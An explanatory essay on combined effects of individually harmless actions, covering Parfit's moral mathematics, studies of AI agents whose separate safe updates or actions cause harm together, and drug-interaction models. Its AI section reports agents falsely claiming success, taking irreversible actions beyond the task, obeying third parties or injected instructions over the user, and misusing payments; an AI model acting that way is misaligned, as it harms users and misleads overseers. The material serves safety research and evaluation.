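Neither rule gives 10 in either row. If H is the harm from both actions and I is their interaction measured in harm, the solo harms add up to H − I and the marginal harms add up to H + I. Switching rules therefore reverses the sign of the error but doesn't change its size. The average of the two sums is H, which is why the average effects in the balanced experiment with two cleaners added up correctly for the pair. But calculating a marginal harm requires knowing the pair's harm, so this average can't predict the harm from an untested pair.

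Another correct method is to take the actions in order and add up the extra harm each one causes given those before it. The poisons then give 10 + 0 and the ingredients 0 + 10. The total is right for any number of actions in any order, but the credit or blame for each action depends on the order. All the blame for the poisoning goes to the first poisoner, while in the ingredients example it goes to the person who adds the second ingredient.

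### Parfit on acts that harm together

Marginal values are usually a good guide for one person whose choice doesn't affect what others do. The philosopher Derek Parfit argues for them in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a hundred trapped miners whom four people can rescue by standing on a platform that works a lift. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other lives alone. The other four can save the miners anyway, so the marginal value of joining them is zero, and the fifth person should save the ten. If the credit were divided equally, each of the five rescuers would get 20 lives, so the fifth person would seem to do more good by joining, and ten people would die needlessly.

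In a second version, only four people are available, all four are needed to save the hundred, and one of them could save fifty lives elsewhere. An equal share is now 25 lives, which makes leaving look better, although a hundred people would die so that fifty could be saved. The marginal value of staying is 100 lives, against 50 for leaving. By this measure, each of the four rescuers saves a hundred people, for a sum of 400. Parfit sees no objection, because each does save a hundred with the help of the others. Each person can use the marginal figure to decide what to do, but the sum of the figures is not the number of lives saved.

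Marginal values are misleading when five people stand on the platform and four would have been enough. Each person's marginal value is zero, although together they save a hundred lives. Parfit describes a harmful counterpart in which two people shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed the victim. Given what the other does, neither shooter makes any difference, just as neither poisoner does. If only the effects of each act mattered, neither shooter would have acted wrongly, which Parfit considers absurd.

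Parfit's solution is that an act which harms no one may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He defines the responsible group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Without the word "smallest", anyone could belong to the group, because the victim would also have survived if X, Y and Fred Astaire, who wasn't involved, had all acted differently. Parfit acknowledges that the definition still needs refining for the five rescuers. The miners would have died if any two of them had stayed away, so there are ten smallest groups instead of one.

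We need Parfit's solution for the poisons but not for the ingredients. If any one ingredient were missing, the drink would be harmless, so each person harms the victim even when we consider the acts one at a time.

Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, doubts that the two shots together count as harmful on Parfit's own test. To decide whether X's shot harms the victim, Parfit compares what happened with the nearest alternative, in which X holds fire and Y still shoots. The nearest alternative to both shots may likewise be one in which only one person holds fire, and then the victim still dies. Parfit's definition does specify an alternative in which everyone in the group acts differently, but Petersson finds that choice arbitrary given how Parfit treats single acts.

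Petersson suggests that if each shot is wrong, it is wrong because it starts a process that tends to kill, and that its membership of the set adds nothing. Such a tendency counts against an act but does not always make it wrong. If X's shot also saved someone else's life, X could be right to fire, though it would have been better to save that life without shooting anyone. This account fits the poisons well but is harder to apply to an ingredient that starts no harmful process by itself. In that case, however, the marginal harm already explains what is wrong.

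Parfit later withdrew his solution. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) says that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what people do together. He distinguishes what someone should do given all the facts from what they should do given their evidence. Given all the facts, the two shooters acted wrongly together, but neither acted wrongly individually. Blame depends on the evidence and on what each person intended. A shooter who doesn't know about the other has every reason to expect to kill, and so is to blame. If the two agreed beforehand, each made it more likely that the other would shoot, and is to blame for that.

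We can apply this idea to the poisons and ingredients. Suppose one person believes that the other will act with probability p, whatever they themselves do. The expected difference that their own act makes is

expected extra harm = solo harm + p × interaction

The expected extra harm is 10 − 10p for a poisoner and 10p for someone adding an ingredient. If the other person is 90% likely to act, that comes to 1 for the poison and 9 for the ingredient. The solo value is the expected extra harm when p = 0, and the marginal value is the expected extra harm when p = 1. Unless p is exactly 1, the poisoner has a reason to stop, since holding back can't make things worse and might prevent the death.

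If each poisoner is certain that the other will act, the formula gives zero for both. Parfit accepts this and looks at their motives instead. For example, someone who shoots to shield another from responsibility may deserve blame even though the shot makes no difference. Readers who think the act itself must be wrong will find this unsatisfying and may prefer Petersson's account.

The draft also compares such cases to positions on a map where better outcomes are higher ground. When each of two people does the harmful thing and neither can improve matters alone, they are in a flat valley. They can also be on the lower of two peaks, where a change by either person alone makes things worse but a change by both would make them better. The factory with neither new machines nor training is on a lower peak.

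One person who controls both actions can get stuck in the same places by reviewing a plan one action at a time. Removing just one poison changes nothing, so a reviewer who looks for a single helpful change finds none and keeps both. To find the 10 points of harm, the reviewer has to compare the plan with one that contains neither poison.

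## Joint side effects, in general and in AI agents

A reviewer who tried each action alone would catch both poisons but neither inert ingredient, because the ingredients form a poison only when they react. A joint side effect is an unintended outcome of this sort, produced by a combination of actions but by none of them alone. Examples include the gas from the two bathroom cleaners and getting locked out after lending out the house key and leaving the spare at work.

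Joint side effects are the extreme case of complements, since each action alone produces none of the outcome. They can also be good. For example, two flatmates who each open a window to air their own rooms may get a pleasant breeze through the hall.

### How harmless actions do harm together

In the simplest mechanism, an outcome needs two conditions and each action supplies one. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an AI agent, which is an AI model that carries out tasks using software tools. Members of a certain group may use the bank accounts in the agent's memory. One update adds Bob to the group, and another adds a bank account to the memory. Bob has no account to use after only the first update, and no permission after only the second. After both, he can use the account, although nobody decided that he should.

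An action can also remove the safeguard that made another action safe. Suppose someone switches off the kitchen's electricity to replace a socket. Touching the bare wires is then harmless, and so is switching the electricity back on when nobody is touching them. But if a flatmate turns the power back on to boil a kettle during the repair, the person at the socket gets a shock. That person may well have checked the wires first, but the check was valid only while the power stayed off.

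Several actions can together use up a limited resource. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) describes an agent that had to send $200 to each of a user's eight coworkers through a simulated payment app. It paid one of them twice. The extra $200 emptied the app balance, so the agent charged the last coworker's payment to the user's card. The duplicate payment was a mistake in itself, but the card charge was a joint side effect, because no single payment would have emptied the balance.

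The double payment happened because an earlier action can change the state in which a later one takes place. After the first payment to Alex, the app returned an error that did not show whether the money had moved. Paying again would have been right if the first payment had failed, but it had succeeded. In another run of the same task, the same model looked up its past payments before deciding whether to pay again, found the $200 and moved on to the next coworker. The task's automatic grader passed both runs. It checked who received money and whether each payment was $200, so a second $200 payment to Alex did not affect the result.

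The order of two actions can matter when one changes the state in which the other is taken. Copying files to a backup drive and then deleting the originals is safe, but deleting them first leaves nothing to copy. The interaction formula compares sets of actions, so its users must treat each order as a separate combination.

These mechanisms overlap. The electric shock, for instance, also needs two conditions: a hand on the wire and a live wire. The distinctions are still useful because they help a reviewer decide where to look. A reviewer who checks what each update permits may find Bob's access to the account, but will not notice an empty balance without adding up the payments.

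### Seeking a joint effect on purpose

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose using joint effects deliberately. They look for ways to build a powerful AI that changes the world very little, so that it is safe even if its goal is badly chosen. But some useful tasks require a large change. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and people have a laser that could stop it but don't know where to aim. A low-impact AI that knew where to aim would withhold the answer, because saving the planet would be an enormous impact.

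Their solution is to split the answer between two AIs. One outputs the horizontal coordinate and judges its own impact assuming the other's output will be scrambled. In that case the laser would almost certainly miss, so giving the correct horizontal coordinate would change very little. The other AI does the same with the vertical coordinate. People then enter both coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid.

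Suppose the laser can point at 100 horizontal and 100 vertical positions, and only one of the 10,000 combinations hits. Random guesses at both coordinates hit 0.01% of the time. The chance of a hit rises to 1% if one coordinate is correct and the other is a random guess, and to 100% if both are correct. In percentage points, the interaction is 100 − 1 − 1 + 0.01 = 98.01, so nearly all of the effect is joint.

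Everyone wants the asteroid stopped, so stopping it isn't a side effect. But each coordinate would look just as harmless if the target were a city. Limiting what each AI does alone doesn't protect against the combined effects of their outputs, so safety depends on the people who decide which outputs to combine. It also depends on how each AI behaves when it wrongly assumes that the other output is scrambled, as it does here. An AI might take a further step that is harmless only if that assumption is true.

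### Why two safe sets can make an unsafe one

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) uses the mechanism with two necessary conditions to prove a theorem about AI agents. A capability in his model is something a system can do, such as searching for flights or querying a database. A rule specifies which capabilities must be present for others to become available. In his example, an agent planning a trip to Paris can book a flight only once it has found the best price and checked the visa requirements.

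The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the system can reach from that set. You can find it by repeatedly applying every rule whose conditions are all present and adding the results to the set, until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities.

The theorem states that merging two safe sets of capabilities can produce an unsafe one, so the collection of safe sets is not closed under union. The proof needs only three capabilities (u₁, u₂ and a forbidden one, f) and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together make f available.

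| Starting set | Does the rule apply? | Closure | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | No, because u₂ is missing | u₁ | Yes |
| u₂ | No, because u₁ is missing | u₂ | Yes |
| u₁ and u₂ | Yes | u₁, u₂ and f | No |

In the banking example, u₁ is Bob's membership of the group, u₂ is the account in memory, and f is Bob's access to the account.

Spera also argues that no simpler example exists. Any example needs at least three elements, two different safe capabilities and a forbidden result. It also needs a rule with more than one condition. If every rule had just one, we could trace any result of the merged set back through a chain of rules to a single starting capability. That capability came from one of the two original sets, so that set could have reached the forbidden result alone and was not safe to begin with.

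A diagram in which each arrow runs from one capability to another therefore can't represent the problem without an artificial capability such as "having both u₁ and u₂". Spera accepts that this works but notes that the artificial capability isn't something the system can do. His alternative resembles the household's list of forbidden pairs. A merged set is unsafe if and only if it contains a minimal unsafe set, meaning one that becomes safe when any one member is removed. The example has two of these, f by itself and the pair u₁ and u₂.

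In this model, removing capabilities from a safe set always leaves a safe set, because fewer capabilities can't trigger more rules. Removing a safeguard, however, can make a safe set unsafe. For example, a person touching bare wires is safe with the power off but not once it comes on. The model can include a safeguard only by treating its absence as a capability. Capabilities in the model also never run out, so a shared balance would need a rule for each set of payments that exceeds it.

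Spera grants that the mathematical point is old. It was already known for systems of if-then rules in logic, and security researchers have studied for decades how separate permissions can combine to give someone more access than intended. He claims to be the first to prove it formally for AI agents assembled from separate capabilities. He concludes that checking every component separately does not guarantee that the whole is safe, which is correct for any system with such rules. But the theorem does not establish how often a forbidden result depends on several conditions at once.

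To find out how common such rules are, Spera examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public datasets, ToolBench and TaskBench. He reports that 42.6% contained at least one "conjunctive dependency", meaning a step that needed two or more others together. The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. He identified the ToolBench dependencies with an automatic rule. Two people labelled a tenth of those records by hand and agreed well with each other, but he acknowledges that the rule could still count too many or too few. He lists results from two further datasets as pending.

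A conjunctive dependency can be harmless, such as booking a flight after checking both the price and the visa requirements. The 42.6% is the share of records with the structure that the theorem needs, and it could be just as high if no harmful combination existed. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ and discloses a provisional patent on his methods, so he may have a financial interest in their use.

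### Plausible steps that end in harm

To establish that an agent's actions had a joint side effect, researchers need to know what each action does alone. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, measured something looser. They tested 13 AI models as coding agents on 716 tasks, each in an isolated copy of a software project where the agent's commands had real effects. The tasks fall into three groups:

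- In 289 tasks, the project's files or tools contain malicious instructions.
- In 186 tasks, the agent can carry out an ordinary request in a safe way or a risky one, and there is no attacker.
- In 241 tasks, notes or settings in the project show that carrying out the request directly would be unsafe.

Hu and colleagues counted a run as "compositional harm" if the harm came from a sequence of actions that each looked benign. A language model judged this from the run's record, and fixed rules also flagged patterns such as reading sensitive data and then sending it elsewhere. The denominator excludes runs in which the agent achieved nothing useful, or refused even though it had a safe option.

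The rate ranged from 5.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 37.6% for DeepSeek-R1, with a mean of 21.0% across the 13 models. An attacker wasn't necessary, since the pooled rate was 15.0% in tasks with a choice between safe and risky methods, compared with 23.0% in those with malicious instructions and 24.1% in those with warnings. The rate was especially high, at 32.9%, in tasks about unauthorised access, where the harm often depends on who has permission to see something and where it ends up.

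Every task in SABER contains an opportunity to do harm, so these rates don't predict how often agents cause harm in everyday work. Most of the harm also took a simpler form than compositional harm. Claude Opus 4.6 violated safety in 54.7% of the counted runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 84.7%, so compositional harm accounted for roughly a tenth of Claude's harmful runs and 44% of DeepSeek's.

The bigger difficulty is that an action can look benign but be harmful on its own. In one task, the agent can free disk space with a quick tool that also deletes other projects' files. Using it is harmful whatever else the agent does, but a judge reading a list of commands might see only a routine cleanup. Several small harms could also add up without interacting. The measure doesn't require anyone to run the actions separately, so the 21.0% may include both kinds of case along with true joint side effects.

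### Hazards tested separately and together

Lia and Dipta did test hazards separately as well as together, but these hazards were in the agent's surroundings rather than among its own actions. They started with 618 tasks in a simulated world of nine apps. Each task had a version without hazards, one version for each suitable hazard, and a version with all of them together. They tested 16 models in 202,290 runs. The table gives the average share of tasks that the models completed correctly.

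| Hazard in the agent's surroundings | Tasks passed | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Someone else asks to change what the user decided | 37.7% | 31.8 |
| A record contains an instruction unrelated to the task | 62.8% | 6.7 |
| Someone asks for a change in an app that the task doesn't need | 53.6% | 15.9 |
| An error doesn't reveal whether an action took effect | 56.6% | 12.9 |
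| Sum of the four separate losses | – | 67.3 |
| All hazards together | 31.3% | 38.2 |

Subtracting the four separate losses would leave a pass rate of 2.2%, below the actual 31.3%. For task failure, the hazards are substitutes, like the two unlocked doors. An agent can fail a task only once, so adding the losses counts many failures more than once. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the separate losses add up to 125.5 points, although it passed only 92.5% of the tasks to begin with.

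Some overlap would occur by chance even if the hazards were unrelated. Lia and Dipta calculated that if the hazards caused failures independently, the average pass rate with all of them present would be 21.4%. Each of the 16 models had a higher pass rate than the one calculated for it this way, which suggests that the hazards tend to spoil the same tasks.

Four models passed more tasks when all the hazards were present than when the only hazard was the request to change what the user decided. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, passed 56.0% with all the hazards and 45.6% with that request alone. Several odd requests at once may make a model more suspicious, but the pass rates aren't enough to confirm this.

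New failures could still occur even if the total loss is smaller, so Lia and Dipta recorded seven types of failure and compared each run that had all the hazards with the matching single-hazard runs. Of the failures in the combined runs, 18.9% appeared in none of the matching runs, and 21.1% appeared in more than one. They think the 18.9% suggests that some failures emerge only when hazards coexist, but call it an upper bound.

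The true figure could be much lower, because models don't behave the same way every time. Suppose one hazard causes a certain failure in half of all runs, whatever other hazards are present. About half of the combined runs with that failure would be matched to a single-hazard run without it. If no other hazard caused the failure either, the comparison would wrongly count these cases as interactions.

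The overall rate of each failure gives a second way to look for joint effects. Each rate is the share of runs with that failure, averaged over the 16 models.

| Type of failure | No hazard | Highest rate with one hazard | All hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible effect outside the task | 1.5% | 25.2% | 20.0% |
| Following the unrelated instruction | 0.0% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| Attempting a change in an app the task doesn't need | 0.5% | 24.5% | 17.9% |
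| Claiming success or actions falsely | 27.4% | 59.3% | 61.4% |
| Obeying someone else over the user | 0.0% | 43.1% | 36.5% |
| Handling the unclear error wrongly | 0.0% | 49.7% | 48.9% |
| Stopping without reporting back | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Only two kinds of failure are more common with all the hazards than with the worst single hazard, and the larger difference is 2.1 points. These averages can hide joint failures in particular tasks, but they give little reason to think that such failures are frequent. Each hazard also lowers the pass rate on its own, so even an interaction among them would not be a case of harmless parts producing harm.

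### Updates that were safe alone

Zhang and colleagues came much closer to testing directly for joint side effects. They studied the harness of an AI agent, the software around the model that determines what it remembers, what instructions it receives and which tools it can use. Some agents update their own harness as they gain experience. Developers who test these updates one at a time could miss the joint side effect of a pair like Bob's permission and the bank account.

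For each test, Zhang and colleagues took two updates to different parts of the harness and ran the same task with neither update, with each one alone, and with both, which are the four situations in the interaction formula. They kept a pair only if the agent was safe without either update, and both safe and useful with each one alone. They counted a failure if the agent violated safety with both updates and the record of the run showed that the violation arose from using them together. They did not design any of the updates as attacks, and they fixed the list of pairs before looking at the joint results.

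They also tested sets of three updates, which had to pass in all seven smaller configurations: no updates, each update alone, and each pair. The table shows the results in three existing test environments for agents.

| Test environment | Updates combined | Combinations tested | Passed every smaller test | Failed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 2 | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
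| Agent Security Bench | 2 | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |
| AgentDojo | 3 | 540 | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent Security Bench | 3 | 681 | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

The percentages are shares of the combinations that had passed every smaller test. In total, 43 pairs and 18 sets of three failed. The sets of three are higher-order interactions, like the three nurses' days off, so a developer who had tested every pair but no sets of three would have approved all 18.

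The rates differ partly because the environments differ. All the AgentDojo results come from 60 versions of one banking task, in which the user asks for a refund calculation, and from only 11 updates. The 22 failures may therefore reflect a few underlying problems that recur. The 18.2% for Agent-SafetyBench is based on two failures.

Agent Security Bench is broader, with 47 tasks for ten agents in fields such as finance, medicine and education. Each agent gained one new tool that could have serious consequences, such as a controller that shuts down a system. Zhang and colleagues began by discarding any update package if the agent used this tool with only one of the package's updates. The much lower failure rate on this benchmark probably better reflects what happens across varied tasks, although the setup is still artificial.

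The study is good evidence that updates can pass separate tests and fail together, but weak evidence about how often they do. All of its results come from one model, Qwen3-32B, and Zhang and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate how common such failures are in any deployed system. A language model can behave differently when it repeats a task, so one safe run doesn't prove that an update is always safe alone. Their requirement for evidence of joint use makes a chance result less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

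A joint side effect may also stay hidden long after both updates are in place. Bob could join the group in March and the agent could store the bank account in June. Tests of the whole system in July would reveal the problem only if one of them had Bob ask for the account. Software testers face the same difficulty with faults that only particular combinations of settings trigger.

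## Drug interactions as a worked case

Terfenadine, an allergy drug introduced in the 1980s, was normally safe when taken alone. Reports later emerged of dangerous heart rhythms and sudden deaths in people who had combined it with ketoconazole (an antifungal drug), erythromycin (an antibiotic) or even grapefruit juice.

Pharmacologists have studied combinations of this kind more closely than almost anyone else. They can give the same drugs at the same doses to many patients or dishes of cells and compare the results with those of each drug alone. They have also argued since the 1930s about what result to expect when two drugs don't interact.

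### Two ways for drugs to interact

In a pharmacokinetic interaction, one drug changes the concentration of another, for example by slowing its breakdown. In a pharmacodynamic interaction, both drugs act on the same bodily function, and their concentrations need not change.

*The Challenges of Predicting Drug-Induced QTc Prolongation in Humans* gives terfenadine as the most dramatic pharmacokinetic example. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of methods for predicting human doses, traces the trouble to a blocked enzyme, and the case report *Torsade de pointes associated with long-term antiretroviral drugs* explains how such drugs disturb the heart:

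1. An enzyme called CYP3A4 normally converts most of a terfenadine dose into another substance, fexofenadine, before it reaches the general circulation.
2. Ketoconazole inhibits CYP3A4, so unconverted terfenadine builds up in the blood.
3. Terfenadine blocks the hERG channel, a pore through which potassium leaves heart muscle cells after each beat.
4. With less potassium leaving, the cells take longer to reset. A doctor sees this on an electrocardiogram as a longer QT interval.
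5. A long QT interval makes torsade de pointes more likely. This is a fast, abnormal heart rhythm that can cause sudden death.

Fexofenadine is much safer for the heart. According to *New Insights into Ion Channels*, terfenadine blocks half of the current through the hERG channel at 31 to 300 nanomolar, depending on the experiment, while fexofenadine does so only at a concentration more than 100 times higher.

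Ketoconazole therefore turns a normal dose of terfenadine into something like an overdose. *Drug-drug interactions and QT prolongation as a commonly assessed cardiac effect* reports that actual overdoses and liver impairment also raised terfenadine to concentrations associated with the abnormal rhythm. In principle, researchers could have discovered the danger without ketoconazole, by studying how the heart responds to higher concentrations of terfenadine alone. *Beyond Body Weight* says the usual tests missed it because people and laboratory animals break the drug down efficiently when they take nothing else, and because drug developers had no routine preclinical test for a longer QT interval. The manufacturer withdrew terfenadine after regulators had approved fexofenadine as a drug in its own right. Fexofenadine relieves allergies and doesn't depend on CYP3A4 to make it safe.

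One drug can interact in several ways. *Pharmacokinetics of antifungal drugs* lists four for flucytosine, which treats fungal infections:

- Drugs that damage the kidneys, such as amphotericin B, can raise its concentration.
- Certain antiviral drugs block the enzyme that breaks down fluorouracil, a toxic substance associated with flucytosine treatment.
- Cancer drugs and drugs that suppress the immune system add to its damage to the bone marrow, which is a pharmacodynamic interaction.
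- Cytarabine, a cancer drug, interferes with the protein that carries flucytosine into the fungus, so flucytosine no longer works.

The first three increase harm, while cytarabine removes a benefit. A doctor who watched only for new side effects could miss that the antifungal treatment was failing until the infection got worse.

### When the same interaction helps and harms

Fluorouracil is a cancer drug that the body breaks down with an enzyme called dihydropyrimidine dehydrogenase (DPD). Two antiviral drugs, sorivudine and brivudine, inhibit this enzyme. *Pharmacokinetics of antifungal drugs* therefore warns against giving either of them with flucytosine, and says that doctors must not start flucytosine within four weeks after a patient stops taking them. A patient could finish an antiviral course, wait two weeks and still be at risk, even though no prescription listed the two drugs together.

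Researchers first saw the same chemistry as an advantage in mice with cancer. Ben-Efraim, Shoval and de Clercq studied fluorouracil together with brivudine (bromovinyldeoxyuridine) in *Enhancing effect of bromovinyldeoxyuridine on antitumour activity of 5-fluorouracil in mice* (1986). They cite earlier work in which a breakdown product of brivudine strengthened fluorouracil's effect on leukaemia in mice, most likely by slowing the removal of fluorouracil. If fluorouracil stays in the body longer, it can do more damage to both the tumour and the patient. Whether the interaction is good or bad depends on the dose and on which of those effects is larger. A doctor who knew about the interaction could in theory give less fluorouracil, but one who didn't would give the usual dose and poison the patient.

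Some people have too little DPD without taking any antiviral drug. *Dihydropyrimidine dehydrogenase deficiency and fluorouracil-related toxicity* (Milano, Etienne and colleagues, 1999) reports DPD measurements from 53 patients who had unexpected toxic effects from fluorouracil treatment. In 19 of them, DPD activity was below 70% of the population average from an earlier study. The usual dose was dangerous by itself for these patients, so the value assigned to the dose alone depends on which patient is used as the baseline. The other 34 had no significant deficiency, so low DPD cannot explain every case.

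### Bliss independence

To tell whether two drugs interact, we need to estimate what effect they would have together if they didn't. Adding their separate effects doesn't give a reliable estimate, because a drug that kills 50% of the cells in a dish and one that kills 60% can't together kill 110%.

Chester Bliss proposed a solution in 1939. If the drugs act independently, each kills the same fraction of cells whether or not the other is present. Out of 100 cells, a drug that kills 50% leaves 50 alive. A drug that kills 60% then kills 30 of those 50, so 20 survive and the pair has killed 80%. Koizumi and Iwami (2014), in *Mathematical modeling of multi-drugs therapy*, use these percentages for two drugs that inhibit a virus. If y₁ and y₂ are the fractions affected by each drug alone, Bliss independence gives

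expected effect = y₁ + y₂ − y₁y₂

A larger effect than expected is called synergy and a smaller one antagonism. The interaction formula used for the cleaners gives the two drugs an interaction of 80 − 50 − 60 + 0 = −30 percentage points, which makes them substitutes, because either drug alone would kill some of the same cells. Bliss's rule already accounts for this overlap, and the interaction is zero if we apply the formula to the logarithm of the surviving fraction.

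### Loewe additivity

Pharmacologists who follow Siegfried Loewe add up doses instead of effects. They treat one drug as if it were a stronger or weaker version of the other. For two drugs at doses x₁ and x₂, the expected effect is the one that satisfies

x₁/X₁ + x₂/X₂ = 1

where X₁ is the dose of drug 1 that would produce that effect alone, and X₂ is the corresponding dose of drug 2. Half of the dose needed from one drug plus half of the dose needed from the other should therefore be just enough.

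In an example from Koizumi and Iwami, 4 units of drug A alone have the same effect as 5 units of drug B alone. A mixture of 1 unit of A and 2 units of B also has that effect. The mixture contains 1/4 of the dose of A and 2/5 of the dose of B that would be needed alone, and these fractions add up to 0.65. Because the sum is less than 1, the mixture achieves the effect with less than the expected dose and counts as synergistic. Calculating this sum requires knowing how each drug's effect changes with dose, while using Bliss independence requires only one measurement of each drug alone.

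Loewe's approach works well for thresholds like the shelf that collapses under two boxes, because it compares their combined weight with what the shelf can hold. Someone who tested each box separately and combined the results with Bliss's formula would expect no collapse, since neither box has any effect alone.

### A drug that interacts with itself

One way to compare the two rules is to "combine" a drug with itself. Pharmacologists call this a sham experiment, because the second drug is just another dose of the first. The invented drugs in this table differ in how steeply their effects rise with dose.

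| Effect of one dose | Effect of a double dose | Expected under Loewe | Expected under Bliss | Conclusion under Bliss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 50% | 9.75% | Synergy |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% | No interaction |
| 50% | 60% | 60% | 75% | Antagonism |

For the steep drug, Bliss's formula gives 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0975, or 9.75%. A double dose affects 50%, so a researcher who used the formula would conclude that the drug is synergistic with itself. Loewe's rule always gives the right answer when a drug is combined with itself, because it treats two single doses as one double dose.

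The two rules agree for the middle drug because its second dose kills the same share of the remaining cells as its first. Bliss's formula passes the sham experiment at every dose only if this pattern continues, so that the surviving fraction falls exponentially with dose. *Combination Cancer Therapy and Reference Models for Assessing Drug Synergy in Glioblastoma* lists this requirement among the limitations of Bliss independence.

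*The many dimensions of combination therapy* recounts how Greco and colleagues used the sham experiment to argue for Loewe's rule in general. A defender of Bliss can reply that his formula applies to drugs with separate mechanisms, while the sham experiment combines a drug with itself. *Assessing the Effect of Mycotoxin Combinations* makes this reply for mould toxins. The reply seems right, but it helps only a researcher who knows how both drugs work.

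In 1992, researchers at a conference in Saariselkä, Finland, agreed to stop arguing over which rule was best and instead specify which they had used, as "Bliss synergy" or "Loewe synergy". Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015), in *What is synergy?*, think this left the practical problem unsolved. The same mixture can be synergistic under one rule and antagonistic under the other, and they say researchers tend to favour whichever rule sets the lower expectation because it makes synergy easier to find. They propose reserving "strong synergy" for mixtures that exceed both expectations. If Bliss's rule predicts 10%, Loewe's predicts 50% and the mixture achieves 30%, they would call it weak synergy.

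When the concern is harm, it is dangerous to underestimate a combined effect. If one dose poisoned 5% of patients and a double dose poisoned 50%, a doctor who relied on Bliss's formula would expect the double dose to poison fewer than 1 patient in 10, but it would poison half of them. When two drugs may act in the same way, it is safer to calculate the expected harm both by Bliss's formula and by treating them as doses of a single drug, then plan for the worse result.

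For larger mixtures of antibiotics and similar drugs, Bliss's rule has been more accurate than Loewe's. Russ and Kishony (2018), in *Additivity of inhibitory effects in multidrug combinations*, tested up to ten drugs at once on three species of bacteria and one yeast. Bliss's rule stayed accurate as they added drugs, while Loewe's became steadily less accurate. Under Loewe's rule, the total dose needed to stop growth should stay the same however many drugs are combined, if we measure each dose as a fraction of the amount needed when that drug is used alone. Russ and Kishony found that this total rises with the square root of the number of drugs, so a mixture of nine would need about three times as much as a single drug. This is a general trend, and particular pairs can still interact strongly.

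### Predicting three drugs from pairs

Bliss's formula uses only the effects of single drugs. Wood, Nishida and colleagues (2012), in *Mechanism-Independent Method for Predicting Response to Multidrug Combinations in Bacteria*, asked how much better the prediction gets if researchers also measure every pair. Write g₁ for the growth rate of bacteria treated with drug 1, as a fraction of their growth without drugs, and g₁₂ for their growth with drugs 1 and 2 together. For three drugs, Wood and colleagues use

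g₁₂₃ = g₁g₂₃ + g₂g₁₃ + g₃g₁₂ − 2g₁g₂g₃

The formula starts from Bliss's prediction, g₁g₂g₃. For each pair, it then subtracts the growth that Bliss's rule predicts from the measured growth, multiplies the difference by the growth that the remaining drug allows, and adds the result. Collecting the terms gives the expression above.

Wood and colleagues illustrate the problem with chloramphenicol, ofloxacin and trimethoprim, three drugs that slow the growth of the bacterium *E. coli*.

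| Drugs present | Measured growth | Expected under Bliss |
|---|---|---|
| Chloramphenicol | 0.58 | – |
| Ofloxacin | 0.47 | – |
| Trimethoprim | 0.39 | – |
| Chloramphenicol and ofloxacin | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Ofloxacin and trimethoprim | below 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Chloramphenicol and trimethoprim | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| All three | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Chloramphenicol and ofloxacin work against each other so much that bacteria grow faster with both than with ofloxacin alone. Ofloxacin and trimethoprim together stop growth almost completely. Yet the three drugs together slow growth exactly as much as Bliss's rule predicts from their separate effects.

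The pair formula shows how this can happen. The antagonism between chloramphenicol and ofloxacin contributes about +0.10 to the prediction, and the synergy between ofloxacin and trimethoprim about −0.11, so they nearly cancel. The remaining pair contributes −0.03, which gives a predicted growth of about 0.07. Bliss's rule is slightly closer in this example. But if a doctor took that as proof that the drugs don't interact and dropped trimethoprim, growth would rise from 0.11 to 0.53.

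Across Wood and colleagues' main experiments with three or four drugs, the pair model explained 90% of the variation in growth, compared with 33% for Bliss's rule. In a broader survey of 93 sets of three drugs, the figures were 95% and 29%. They also estimated that effects requiring all three drugs accounted for only about 3% of the total interaction. They acknowledge that pair measurements could fail badly in principle. For example, if a drug were an enzyme that needed two other substances to work, measuring the substances in pairs would not show what all three do together.

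The formula is less accurate for cancer cells. Zimmer, Katzir and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction of multidimensional drug dose responses based on measurements of drug pairs*, treated human lung cancer cells with doxorubicin, taxol and cisplatin at eight doses each. The formula explained only 60% of the variation, partly because it combines six measurements and is sensitive to errors in each. All three pairs were antagonistic, partly because taxol tends to keep cells from reaching the stage of division at which the other two drugs work best.

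Zimmer and colleagues developed a different model, in which each drug changes the effective dose of the others. With two drugs, the rule is

effective dose of drug 1 = actual dose of drug 1 ÷ (1 + a × r/(1 + r))

where r is the effective dose of drug 2, divided by the dose at which drug 2 alone has half its full effect. The number a describes how drug 2 affects drug 1, and researchers estimate it from measurements of the pair. The model then multiplies the effects that the drugs would have at their effective doses, as Bliss's rule does at their actual doses.

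Salicylate, the active part of aspirin, makes *E. coli* pump other drugs out of the cell. Its value of *a* for ofloxacin is 7.2, so a large dose of salicylate can cut ofloxacin's effective dose to about one eighth. For trimethoprim's effect on ofloxacin, *a* is −0.8, so ofloxacin can act as if its dose were up to five times as large. In this model, many interactions look like terfenadine's, where one drug in effect changes the dose of another, although a good fit doesn't prove that this is the mechanism.

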